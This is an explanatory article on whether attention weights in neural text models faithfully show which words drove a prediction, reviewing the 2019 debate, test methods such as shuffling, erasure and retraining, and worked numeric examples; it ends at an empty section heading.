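# How task type and architecture change the faithfulness of attention weights

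## Attention layers, the three kinds of task, and what faithfulness means

An attention layer is a part of a neural network that reduces a sequence of vectors, usually one for each word of a text, to a single vector by taking a weighted average. The network computes new weights for every text. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the mechanism for translation, and it soon spread to sentiment analysis, question answering and most other work on text. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they are easy to display as a heatmap over the words, with darker shading for heavier weights. Many researchers have read these heatmaps as showing which words a model relied on. Whether that reading is correct depends on the task and on the rest of the network.

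### From words to a weighted average

A network of this kind first replaces each word with a vector from a table that it learned in training. An encoder, which is the part of the network between that table and the attention layer, then turns these word vectors into position vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each of the $T$ places in the text. The attention layer compares each position vector with another vector, the query $q$, and the comparison yields a score $e_i$, which can be any number. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, and the weights give the average:

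$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of position $i$ and $c$ is the context vector, which goes to the output layer. If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If all the scores are equal, every position has weight $1/T$ and the layer computes a plain average. This case is called uniform attention, and it is the baseline in much of the later evidence.

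Two formulas for the score are in common use. Additive attention comes from the translation work of Bahdanau and his co-authors:

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices that bring the position vector and the query into a common space, tanh squeezes each component of the sum to between −1 and 1, and the learned vector $v$ reduces the result to one number. Scaled dot-product attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

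$$e_i = \frac{q^\top h_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of components in each vector. Without the division, long vectors tend to produce very large scores: if the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance $m$. Softmax then puts almost all the weight on one position, and the learning signal that reaches the scores becomes tiny. (In the full transformer, learned matrices first turn each position vector into a key, which meets the query, and a value, which enters the average.) Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran their experiments with both formulas and got generally comparable results, so the choice between them explains little of the later disagreement.

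### Where the query comes from

The source of the query matters more. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) sorts tasks into three types, each with its own kind of query.

A single-sequence task takes one text as input and outputs one label, as in sentiment or topic classification. Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their model gives the review a score of 0.01, which means almost certainly negative, and the heatmap makes "waste" look largely responsible. A review has no second text to supply a query, so the model learns one fixed vector in training and applies it to every review. In the additive formula, the term $W_2 q$ becomes a constant and $v$ serves as the query. Of the input, only a position's own vector then affects its score.

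Pair-sequence tasks take two texts and produce one answer. In natural language inference, the model receives a premise, such as "A man plays a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is asleep", and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. An encoder reduces the hypothesis to a vector, which the attention layer uses as the query to score each word of the premise. With the hypothesis "A man holds an instrument", the same premise would get different weights, ideally with more weight on "guitar". Question answering works the same way, with the question supplying the query and a passage receiving the weights. In the basic model described by Vashishth and colleagues, the classifier receives only the context vector of the first text, so the second text can influence the answer only through the weights.

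In a generation task, such as translation, the model writes a text word by word. A second network, the decoder, keeps a state vector that it updates after each word and uses as the query for the next one. A 20-word translation therefore has 20 separate sets of weights over the source sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues show these weights for "European Economic Area", which their model translated as "zone économique européenne". At "zone" the weight falls on "Area", two words later than in a word-for-word translation, and it then moves back one English word for each of the remaining French words. When the model translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words for the article, which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it.

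In cross-attention, the query comes from one text and the weights fall on another, as in translation and pair-sequence tasks. In self-attention, the query and the weighted positions belong to the same text. Each position serves as a query, so the layer returns a new vector for every position instead of a single summary. A transformer for translation uses self-attention within the encoder and within the decoder, and cross-attention from the decoder to the source. The review classifier uses neither, because its query is fixed and doesn't come from a text.

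### What a position vector contains

Attention layers assign weights to positions, but the reader of a heatmap takes them as weights on words. Weights on positions are also weights on words when the network has no encoder, or only a transformation that treats each word separately. With any other encoder, the vector at each position also holds information about neighbouring or even distant words.

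A recurrent encoder reads the text in order and computes each hidden state from the current word and the previous state. The bidirectional form adds a second network that reads from the end to the beginning, and joins the two states at each position. Most of the models in the 2019 debate are of this type, usually with LSTM units, which help the network retain information over long stretches of text. Each position's vector can then contain information from the whole text, though with a strong emphasis on nearby words. Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem with faithfulness starts here, because the layer computes its weights on these mixed vectors but the heatmap displays them over the original words.

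A convolutional encoder computes the vector at each position from a window of fixed width. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a version that combines a window of one neighbour on each side with a window of two on each side, so words more than two positions away cannot affect the vector. Adding layers extends this range. Connecting every pair of positions in a text of $n$ words with windows of width $k$ takes on the order of $n/k$ layers, or $\log_k n$ if the windows have gaps.

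A transformer encoder is a stack of self-attention layers, six in the original design, each followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Any two positions can exchange information within a single layer. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The original has eight per layer, so its encoder alone produces 48 sets of weights for each position, and anyone who wants a single heatmap must decide how to pick or combine them. The network also adds each attention layer's input to its output, so a position's vector moves up the stack whatever weight it receives. This path is a second route, meaning a way for an input to reach the output without passing through the attention layer being tested. Recurrent models can also have a second route. In the 2014 translation model, the decoder takes its first state directly from the encoder.

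### Faithful and plausible

Attention weights are faithful if inputs with more weight have more effect on the model's output. This definition follows Serrano and Smith, who apply it to the position vectors that enter the attention layer. They regard this as the lowest standard that attention might have to meet. Jain and Wallace use a stricter standard, applying the definition to the words themselves.

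A heatmap is faithful if it marks the words that affected the model's output, even if those words make no sense to a reader. It can be plausible without being faithful, because readers may find the marked words convincing even when the model hardly depended on them.

Human judges can measure only how plausible an explanation is, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and a critic can therefore always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and model. They give the hypothetical example of a method that is unfaithful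 on question answering but faithful on film reviews, the reverse of what Vashishth and colleagues report for attention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same graded view of a different kind of explanation.

### Needed, used, faithful

Much of the argument over attention runs together three questions that call for different experiments.

- Is learned attention needed? It is if a model retrained without it performs clearly worse.
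- Is it used? It is if changing the weights of the already trained model changes its outputs.
- Is it faithful? It is if the weights rank the inputs by their actual effect.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) asked the first question about a set of classification tasks. They trained models with the attention weights frozen at uniform, found little or no loss in performance on several datasets, and concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a good reason to avoid those datasets when testing attention in general, but it doesn't show what happens inside a particular model that learned its weights.

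Such a model can rely on learned attention weights even when it would have been almost as accurate if trained without them. On IMDB film reviews, Vashishth and colleagues measured 90.7% accuracy with learned attention. Training with uniform weights from the start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while imposing them on the finished model lowered it by 6.3 points. When the weights are uniform from the start, the other layers adapt during training; a recurrent encoder, for instance, can learn to make the informative words stand out in the position vectors. Imposing uniform weights after training gives the output layer a different kind of context vector from the one it was trained on.

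Even when a model uses its attention weights, they may not rank positions correctly by their effect on the output. A position's effect depends on both its weight and the value the output layer would assign to its vector. The table gives invented numbers for three words in a review, which the model classifies as positive when its output is above zero. The second column of figures shows the value the output layer would assign to each position vector on its own. The last column shows the output after setting that word's weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1, as Serrano and Smith do in their erasures.

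| Word | Weight | Value of its vector | Weight × value | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| superb | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | −0.14 |
| slow | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 | 2.13 |

The full output is 1.1, so the verdict is positive. Swapping the weights of "film" and "slow" lowers the output to −0.1 and makes the verdict negative, so the model does use its weights. Yet "film" has the largest weight of the three words and the smallest effect. Removing it barely changes the output, while removing "superb" makes the verdict negative.

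Real models add other sources of error. A recurrent encoder may have copied part of "superb" into the vector at "film", in which case even a correct ranking of positions would mislead about which words mattered. Evidence can also be redundant. If a long review contains five strongly negative sentences, each enough to determine the model's decision, erasing the most heavily weighted one changes nothing. Serrano and Smith suggest that this partly explains why such erasures usually left their models' decisions unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models break instructions to avoid a word, similarly treats attention weights as a record of routing and warns against reading them as direct evidence of which information a model uses.

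### The puzzle of 2019

In 2019 several papers reported that attention weights barely matter. Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the weights of a trained classifier with little change in its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed their conclusions, but also found that weighting every position equally did about as well on some datasets. In 2014, by contrast, adding attention had raised the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The results may differ partly because the 2014 baseline compressed the whole sentence into one fixed vector, while the 2019 baselines kept every position vector and changed only the weights. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to the task because the negative results come mostly from text classification. Jain and Wallace did not test translation, but they did test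 question answering and natural language inference. With recurrent encoders, they found only weak agreement on those tasks too between the weights and other measures of a word's importance, so the type of task cannot be the whole explanation.

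## How to test whether attention weights matter in a given model

A test of attention weights either changes the weights or removes inputs in an order based on them, then measures how much the model's output changes. The size of that change also depends on the network's architecture and on details of the test. Anyone testing a particular model therefore has to settle four questions, in this order: which paths lead from the inputs to the output, how to alter the weights, whether to retrain the model with the altered weights, and what to measure.

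### Step 1: trace the routes

This step requires only a diagram of the network. In a film-review classifier, each word affects the output through the position vectors being averaged (the value route) and through the attention weights (the score route). Uniform attention removes only the score route, so each word in a review of $T$ words still contributes, with weight $1/T$.

In the basic pair-sequence model, the second text has only a score route. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, use this design. With $P$ for the first text, $Q$ for the second and $W_o$ for the matrix of the output layer, it reads:

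$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_o \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i(P, Q)\, h_i^P\Big)$$

Replacing $\alpha_i(P,Q)$ with $1/T$ removes $Q$ from the formula, so the model has to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis that it never receives. The test then measures the effect of losing an input. When Vashishth and colleagues retrained such a model with uniform attention on SNLI, a standard collection of premises and hypotheses, accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing achieves with three equally common labels. A second architecture, whose hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder, scored 2.4 points higher than the first with learned attention but fell to the same 33.9% with uniform attention. Removing the model's only access to the hypothesis would have this effect however well or badly the learned weights rank the words of the premise.

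The best remedy is to give the second text its own path to the output layer, for instance by joining its vector to the context vector, and then to train the model once with learned weights and once with uniform ones. Both versions can use both texts, so any difference between them comes from the weighting. If the architecture cannot be changed, the uniform-attention model can be compared with a baseline trained without the second text. If it scores no better than the baseline, it is not using the second text, and its score is not evidence about the ranking of words.

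When attention is made uniform in a translation model, the value vector of every source word still reaches the decoder. But the context vector is the same at every step, so the decoder has to track its place in the sentence through its own state. The diagram of the model should also include any other path by which source information can reach the output. If there is one, a small change in output may mean only that the information took that path.

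The drawing should start from the words rather than the position vectors. A recurrent encoder mixes neighbouring words into each position's vector, so erasing the weight at one position leaves some of its word in the average. To remove that word's influence completely, the tester has to mask or delete the word itself.

Sometimes a model's equations are enough to show that its attention weights are limited. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) describes a recurrent classifier and says its attention "improves interpretability during analysis". As printed, the attention score is $\tanh(W h_i + b)$, without the vector $v$ that usually multiplies the tanh output. For softmax to return one weight per word, this score has to be a single number, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. No word could have more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times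 the weight of another, so the largest possible weight in a 100-word review would be about 7%. If the code follows the formula, a flat heatmap from this classifier may be due more to the limit on the scores than to the review.

### Step 2: choose how to alter the weights

Uniform weights are the simplest choice, since they remove everything that the learned weights contribute. Random weights often have nearly the same effect. Vashishth and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each position and divide it by the total. In a 200-word text the total is about 100, so no word gets much more than 1%, twice its uniform share. On IMDB reviews, imposing random weights on their trained model lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and uniform weights lowered it by 6.3.

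Permutation keeps the learned weights but assigns them to different positions. If the model put 0.85 of its weight on one word, the shuffled version puts 0.85 on another word, which is a bigger disturbance than spreading the weight evenly. If the learned weights were almost uniform, shuffling changes little. Jain and Wallace compute the position vectors once, hold them fixed, shuffle the weights 100 times and run the output layer after each shuffle. They plot the median change in output against the largest weight in the text. The plot separates texts with nearly uniform weights, where shuffling could have little effect, from texts where one word had most of the weight and the output still barely changed.

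Erasure sets one attention weight to zero. Serrano and Smith then rescale the others, because the context vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. They erase the position with the largest weight and, separately, a random position, and compare the effects. Without this control, a small effect could mean either that the position was unimportant or that no single position matters much in that text.

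They also erase positions one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changes. They repeat this in random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient times the weight. If another order often changes the decision after fewer erasures, the attention weights ranked some important positions too low. If the attention order needs the fewest erasures, the result is less conclusive, because a smaller set that none of the orders found may also change the decision. Trying every subset is impractical because a text of only 20 positions has more than a million.

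Replacing all the attention weights at once with uniform, random or permuted ones can show whether a model needs or uses its learned attention, but not whether the weights rank positions correctly. Testing the ranking requires measuring the effect of each position, which can be done by erasure.

### Step 3: retrain, or alter the finished model

Retraining a model with altered attention weights tests whether it needs learned attention, while altering them only at inference, when the trained model processes new texts, tests whether it uses the attention it learned. The other layers can adapt during retraining but not at inference, which is why the two tests gave such different results on IMDB.

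The inference-only test gives the output layer vectors unlike those it was trained on, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the loss of the attention weights and the unfamiliar inputs. A compromise is to freeze the encoder and retrain only the output layer on uniform averages. This lets the output layer adapt to the new vectors while preventing the encoder from moving information to compensate.

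The same choice arises for tests that remove words. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapt ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method from computer vision. They mask the 10% of words that attention or another measure ranks highest, retrain the model on the masked texts and test it. They repeat this with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the scores with those from masking random words. If the ranking is faithful, masking its top words should lower the score more than masking random ones. They replace words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them because the length of a text also carries information.

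Retraining at each step takes a lot of compute and may be infeasible for large models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reduces the compute needed by fine-tuning the model once on texts with masked words, then masking words without further retraining. A statistical test at each step checks that the masked text still resembles the fine-tuning texts. This method suits language models that already have a mask symbol, but it tests rankings of words, so it does not replace an intervention on the attention weights themselves.

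### Step 4: choose the measure

Accuracy is a good measure for testing whether attention is needed, because that test compares how well a retrained model and the original do the task. It is too coarse for the other two questions because it doesn't reflect changes in confidence, and it stays the same when a change corrects one answer and spoils another.

Total variation distance (TVD) compares the model's output before and after the change, whatever the true label:

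$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} |\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}'_k|$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability of label $k$. It runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. With two labels, it is simply the change in the probability of either one.

A decision flip occurs when the most probable label changes. Flips are easy to understand and matter to anyone who uses only the label, but Serrano and Smith warn against using them for tasks with very many possible outputs. A translation model chooses from thousands of words, so almost any disturbance may change its first choice.

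Rank correlation compares the whole order of the weights with another measure of importance. Jain and Wallace use Kendall's $\tau$, which counts pairs of words:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the invented review, the words ranked by attention weight are "film", "superb", "slow". Ranked by the effect of erasing each one, they are "superb", "slow", "film". Only the pair "superb" and "slow" has the same order in both rankings, so $\tau$ is −1/3.

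They use two comparison measures. Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the whole model again and records the TVD between the two outputs. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, and they compute it with the attention weights held fixed. The gradient therefore covers only the value route, while leave-one-out covers both the value route and the score route. In a model where the second text enters only through the query, every word of that text would have a gradient of zero, even if the answer depended on it.

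Neither measure is a perfect standard. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word, which can differ from how much the word contributed, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. The gradient can also be close to zero for an important word if the output is already near its limit. Madsen and colleagues conclude that a correlation with such measures, high or low, shows nothing about faithfulness. This seems too strong for leave-one-out, which measures a real effect of deleting a word, although part of that effect may come from the odd text that remains. Bastings and Filippova object on more practical grounds that a developer who wants to know which words mattered, and trusts these measures enough to judge attention by them, could use them instead.

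### A worked example

The effect of changing the weights is easy to calculate when the output layer is linear and there are two labels. The game-review classifier has an output layer of this kind. The layer computes a number called the logit, $z$, which the model turns into a probability:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i s_i + b, \qquad s_i = w^\top h_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$w$ and $b$ are the learned parameters of the output layer. The token score $s_i$ is the value the layer assigns to position $i$ on its own. It is separate from the attention score $e_i$, which determines the attention weight. With two output logits, as in the game-review classifier, $z$ is the difference between them.

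Now replace the weights $\alpha_i$ with another set $\alpha'_i$. Both sets sum to 1, so whatever some positions gain, others lose. The total amount that moves is half the summed absolute change, and each unit of weight that moves can change the logit by no more than the difference between the highest and the lowest token score. Hence

$$|z' - z| \le \Big(\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} |\alpha'_i - \alpha_i|\Big)\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

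In a four-word text with attention weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05, swapping the weights of the first and third words moves 0.8 of the weight. If the encoder has mixed the context into every position, the token scores might be 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.2. These span only 0.4, so moving 0.8 of the weight can change the logit by at most 0.32. This swap reaches that limit, lowering the logit from 2.36 to 2.04. Without mixing, the scores might be 0, 0.2, 4.0 and −0.2. The limit is then 3.36, and the same swap lowers the logit from 3.40 to 0.20. The table gives the resulting probabilities, with $b = 0$.

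| Weights | Mixed-context scores | Context-free scores |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.914 | 0.968 |
| First and third swapped | 0.885 | 0.550 |
| Uniform | 0.900 | 0.731 |
| Third erased, rest rescaled | 0.894 | 0.500 |

The swap produces a TVD of 0.029 in the first model and 0.418 in the second, although both started with identical attention weights, so the permutation test has detected a difference between the encoders. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute the insensitivity of many recurrent classifiers to similar position vectors. The context vector is always an average of these vectors, so when they are alike, very different weights give nearly the same context vector.

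The bound allows a more precise check than similarity between whole vectors. If the token scores span a narrow range for most texts, no change to the weights can affect the logit much, and a permutation test is unnecessary. Computing the scores takes one multiplication per position. Vector similarity is only a rough guide, because two vectors can point in almost the same direction and still get different token scores if the output layer is sensitive to the component in which they differ.

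Erasing position $i$ changes the logit by an exact amount:

$$z_{\text{without } i} - z = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(z - s_i)$$

A heavily weighted position therefore has little effect if its token score is close to the logit of the whole text, as happened with "film" in the earlier example. In the mixed-context model here, erasing the third word lowers the logit by 0.23, while erasing any other word changes it by 0.02 or less. The third word also has the largest weight, yet every intervention in the table leaves the probability within 0.03 of its original value, so a low TVD after shuffling does not show that the ranking is wrong.

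The context-free column resembles the setting studied in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025), which has a single attention layer, a linear output, two labels, and no encoder that mixes the words. The paper proves that training leads the attention layer to select words more strongly associated with the labels in the data. In that setting, we would expect a large weight on the word with a token score of 4.0. The proof does not extend to recurrent encoders.

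### How the tests mislead

A small TVD may only mean that the output was already close to 0 or 1. If the logit falls from 8 to 5, the probability hardly changes, from 0.9997 to 0.993. The same fall from 1.5 to −1.5 lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.18 and reverses the decision. For the review in Jain and Wallace that contains "what a waste of time", the output was 0.01 and shuffling the attention weights changed it by a median of 0.006. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 is a logit change of 0.48, which is modest but enough to move an output from 0.50 to 0.62. Reporting logits alongside probabilities makes such changes visible.

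Binary classifiers also make alternative weights easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens, and that the model reduces their weights to a single number. If the output layer is linear, 177 of the weights can still vary while the total stays at 1 and the logit stays the same, as long as none becomes negative. A very different set of weights is therefore very likely to give the same output. They point out that answers to questions about CNN news articles, which have many possible values, were much harder to preserve when the weights were shuffled.

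Redundant evidence can make masking tests misleading in long texts. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" leaves enough to recognise a positive review, so a retrained model does just as well and "great" looks unimportant. Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the ranking after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful measure should rank "liked" highest, and the next round masks it. On an artificial problem with 16 input features, four of which carried the same information, the recursive version matched the correct order of removal and the plain version did not. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital notes averaging more than 2,000 words, gradients were found to be faithful only in the recursive test.

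In an erasure test, redundancy makes decisions change very late, whichever ranking sets the order of erasure. If a decision changes after only a few erasures in gradient order but takes hundreds in attention order, the attention weights are more likely to be at fault. Some decisions can never change, because the output layer returns a label for an empty context vector even when every position has been erased, and a text that already had this label will keep it to the end. Serrano and Smith exclude texts whose decision never changed. A tester who counts them as evidence that attention doesn't matter is partly measuring the model's default answer.

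Chance variation between training runs can look like an effect of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the training data. For diabetes notes with a negative label, the attention weights varied widely between seeds, so an artificial set of weights equally far from the original is unremarkable. On short sentences from film reviews, the weights hardly varied. Scores also vary between seeds. On the second task of bAbI, an artificial question-answering set, Madsen and colleagues' recurrent model averaged 68% over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 77%. On that task, a ten-point difference between one run with learned weights and one with uniform weights would not be evidence that the learned weights matter.

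A score under uniform attention is also hard to interpret without a floor to compare it with. In the anemia notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter use, 802 of the 1,262 test cases are positive, so a program that always answers "positive" would get an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Their uniform-attention model scored 0.899 and the learned one 0.938, so a program could get most of the learned model's score without reading the notes. Madsen and colleagues obtain the floor by masking all the text that receives attention. In pair-sequence tasks they leave the other text intact, so their floor includes whatever the model can infer from that text alone. This floor is the counterpart of the Step 1 baseline, which leaves out the second text, and both are needed to tell how much of a score depends on having the two texts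 together.

Rank correlation can be misleadingly low because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose ten words matter in a 200-word review, and attention and leave-one-out both rank those ten at the top, in the same order. The other 190 have tiny weights and tiny effects, in unrelated orders. They account for 17,955 of the 19,900 pairs, and about half of those pairs will agree by chance. $\tau$ is then only about 0.10, despite perfect agreement on the ten words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness, but argue that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention did with either, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It is still prudent to report agreement on the top few words separately.

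A high correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects can also be misleading. If the query is fixed and the encoder treats each word separately, deleting a word is the same as erasing its weight, because the other words' scores don't change and softmax rescales their weights. By the formula for erasure, the effect on the logit then contains the deleted word's weight as a factor. Even random weights in such a network would correlate with leave-one-out effects to some degree, because they control how much each word counts. The correlation is evidence that the heatmap describes this model, but not that training has found a sensible set of weights. Repeating the measurement with random attention weights in place of the learned ones shows how much of the correlation comes from the architecture.

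### Are shuffled weights still the model's own?

Wiegreffe and Pinter have a more basic objection to shuffling. The attention layer computes its weights from the position vectors, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the network. Shuffling breaks the link between the weights and the rest of the network, and the attention layer might not produce the shuffled weights for any text. Jain and Wallace concede that their own altered weights may be unlikely for the trained layer. They also choose new weights for each text separately, without showing that a single model could produce them all. Bastings and Filippova report a related argument by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays the same, and that this is impossible with attention in a deep network.

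The causal argument is weakest for models with a single attention layer just before the output, which most of these tests use. In such a model, a tester can hold the position vectors fixed and change only the weights. The argument is stronger for models with a stack of attention layers, because a change in a lower layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it.

Unfamiliar weights could explain a large change in the output, but they are a poor explanation for an output that stayed the same. If shuffling leaves the output almost unchanged, the trained model's output layer is nearly insensitive to which positions have the weight, at least for that text. It doesn't follow that the original heatmap is no better an explanation than the shuffled one. The model did compute the original weights, and the mixed-context example shows that they can still be highest at the most influential position.

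To find out whether a real model could produce different weights with the same outputs, Wiegreffe and Pinter train one. They start from an ordinary model $b$ and train a second model $a$ to minimise, over all texts,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of weights are. The formula rewards the second model for matching the outputs of the first while spreading its attention differently, and a larger $\lambda$ emphasizes the difference more. The attention layer must produce its weights from the position vectors with the same parameters for every text, which answers the objection that the weights belong to no model. By varying $\lambda$, the tester can see how much the outputs deteriorate as the weights move away from the original, and can compare that distance with the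 variation between random seeds. This training produced models with similar outputs but different attention on four binary classification datasets, though the outputs deteriorated more for a given change in the weights than in Jain and Wallace's search, which lacked this restriction.

Madsen and colleagues object in turn that a model trained for this purpose is no longer the standard model whose attention is being tested. They accept the method as a check on Jain and Wallace's experiment but not as a measure of faithfulness. This seems right, because training a second model can show that the task and architecture permit several heatmaps for the same predictions, but the first model may still depend on its own attention weights.

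In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter freeze the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and transfer them to a simple network that processes each word separately, which they then train on the same task. They also train this network with uniform weights and with weights it learns itself. If the transferred weights help most, they contain information about which words are relevant, and that information doesn't depend on the original encoder. However, the simple network may use this information quite differently from the original model. To learn how much each position affected the original model's answer, the tester has to erase positions in that model and compare the effect with that of erasing a random position, keeping in mind that erasure may create inputs unfamiliar to the model.

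## Single-sequence classification and the negative results of 2019

Most of the evidence against the faithfulness of attention weights comes from one kind of model, a recurrent text classifier with a fixed query and a single attention layer just before the output. The results vary more than the papers' titles suggest, both between datasets and, in one case, between the two labels of the same dataset.

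### Shuffled weights in seven classifiers

Jain and Wallace trained a bidirectional LSTM classifier on each of seven datasets with two labels. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains sentences from film reviews, averaging 19 words, and IMDB contains whole reviews, averaging 179. In two datasets the labels are topics: world or business news in AG News, and baseball or hockey in 20 Newsgroups. In another, the model has to find tweets that mention a bad reaction to a drug. The last two consist of hospital discharge notes of around 2,000 words. In one the model detects diabetes, and in the other it distinguishes chronic from acute anemia.

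The permutation test in "Attention is not Explanation" shuffles each text's attention weights 100 times and takes the median total variation distance (TVD) between the original prediction and the new ones. In many texts this median was close to zero, even when a single word had most of the weight and a reader of the heatmap would have assumed that it decided the label.

However, the median is close to zero whenever more than half of the shuffles have almost no effect, no matter how much the others change the output. If 40 of the 100 shuffles reversed the decision on a review, the median could still be near zero.

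In a second experiment, they searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while keeping the model's output within 0.01 of the original. They often found weights that were nearly as far from the learned ones as possible.

For the notes of diabetic patients, by contrast, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words identify diabetes with high precision, and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight. They call this case "the exception rather than the rule".

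Some arithmetic makes the conjecture plausible. Suppose that 5 of the 1,858 words in an average note indicate diabetes and that the model puts most of its weight on one of them. A random shuffle puts that weight on one of the five about once in 370 tries, so the median shuffle puts it on some other word. In a film review where a third of the position vectors contain the verdict, one shuffle in three would put the weight on such a vector.

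The shuffling test is not very informative for notes without diabetes, which make up 1,295 of the 1,614 test cases. The model presumably predicts "no" for these notes because they contain no sign of the disease, and moving weight from one irrelevant word to another doesn't change that. Softmax weights must still sum to 1, so some words appear dark in the heatmap anyway. Those words may be arbitrary, which would explain why attention on these notes varied so widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. An unchanged output is therefore weaker evidence against attention for these notes than for film reviews, where each label has its own typical words.

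Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate a classifier while using different attention, and their results show the same contrast. With the same emphasis on making attention different, F1 stayed at about 0.90 on IMDB but fell from 0.775 to 0.690 on the diabetes notes. When they separated the diabetes notes by label, it was for diabetic patients that even a small departure from the original weights made the imitation noticeably worse.

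### Retraining with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested their uniform baseline on six of the seven datasets, because some of the tweets in the seventh were no longer available. The table gives the F1 scores of models trained with learned attention and with uniform attention. The last column, calculated from the label counts, gives the F1 score of a classifier that always predicts the label counted as positive.

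| Dataset | Learned | Uniform | Difference | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 0.33 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.67 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.71 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.67 |

The attention layer contributed almost nothing on the two news datasets. The 20 Newsgroups test set has 334 posts, so a difference of 0.008 amounts to about three posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later experiments, reasoning that attention a model doesn't need cannot explain the model.

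"Attention is not not Explanation" drops 20 Newsgroups but keeps SST, which it calls borderline. Learned attention improves F1 over uniform attention by 0.009 on SST, hardly more than on 20 Newsgroups, so the scores alone don't justify treating the two differently. The paper also keeps SST because its attention weights varied little across random seeds, which suggests that training settles on particular words even when the weights add little to the score.

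Dropping the news datasets weakens the case against attention somewhat, because Jain and Wallace found the poorest agreement between attention and gradients on 20 Newsgroups. But the case still has support from IMDB. Learned attention raises F1 there by 0.023 over uniform attention, yet Wiegreffe and Pinter could still train a model with very different attention and the same F1 score.

On anemia, the learned model scores only 0.16 above a program that ignores the text (last column), and uniform attention loses about a quarter of that margin. The corresponding loss is about 15% on diabetes, 10% on IMDB and 1% on AG News. These shares are rough because F1 is not a linear scale, but they suggest that learned attention makes a real difference to the performance of both medical classifiers.

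### Barely needed, still used

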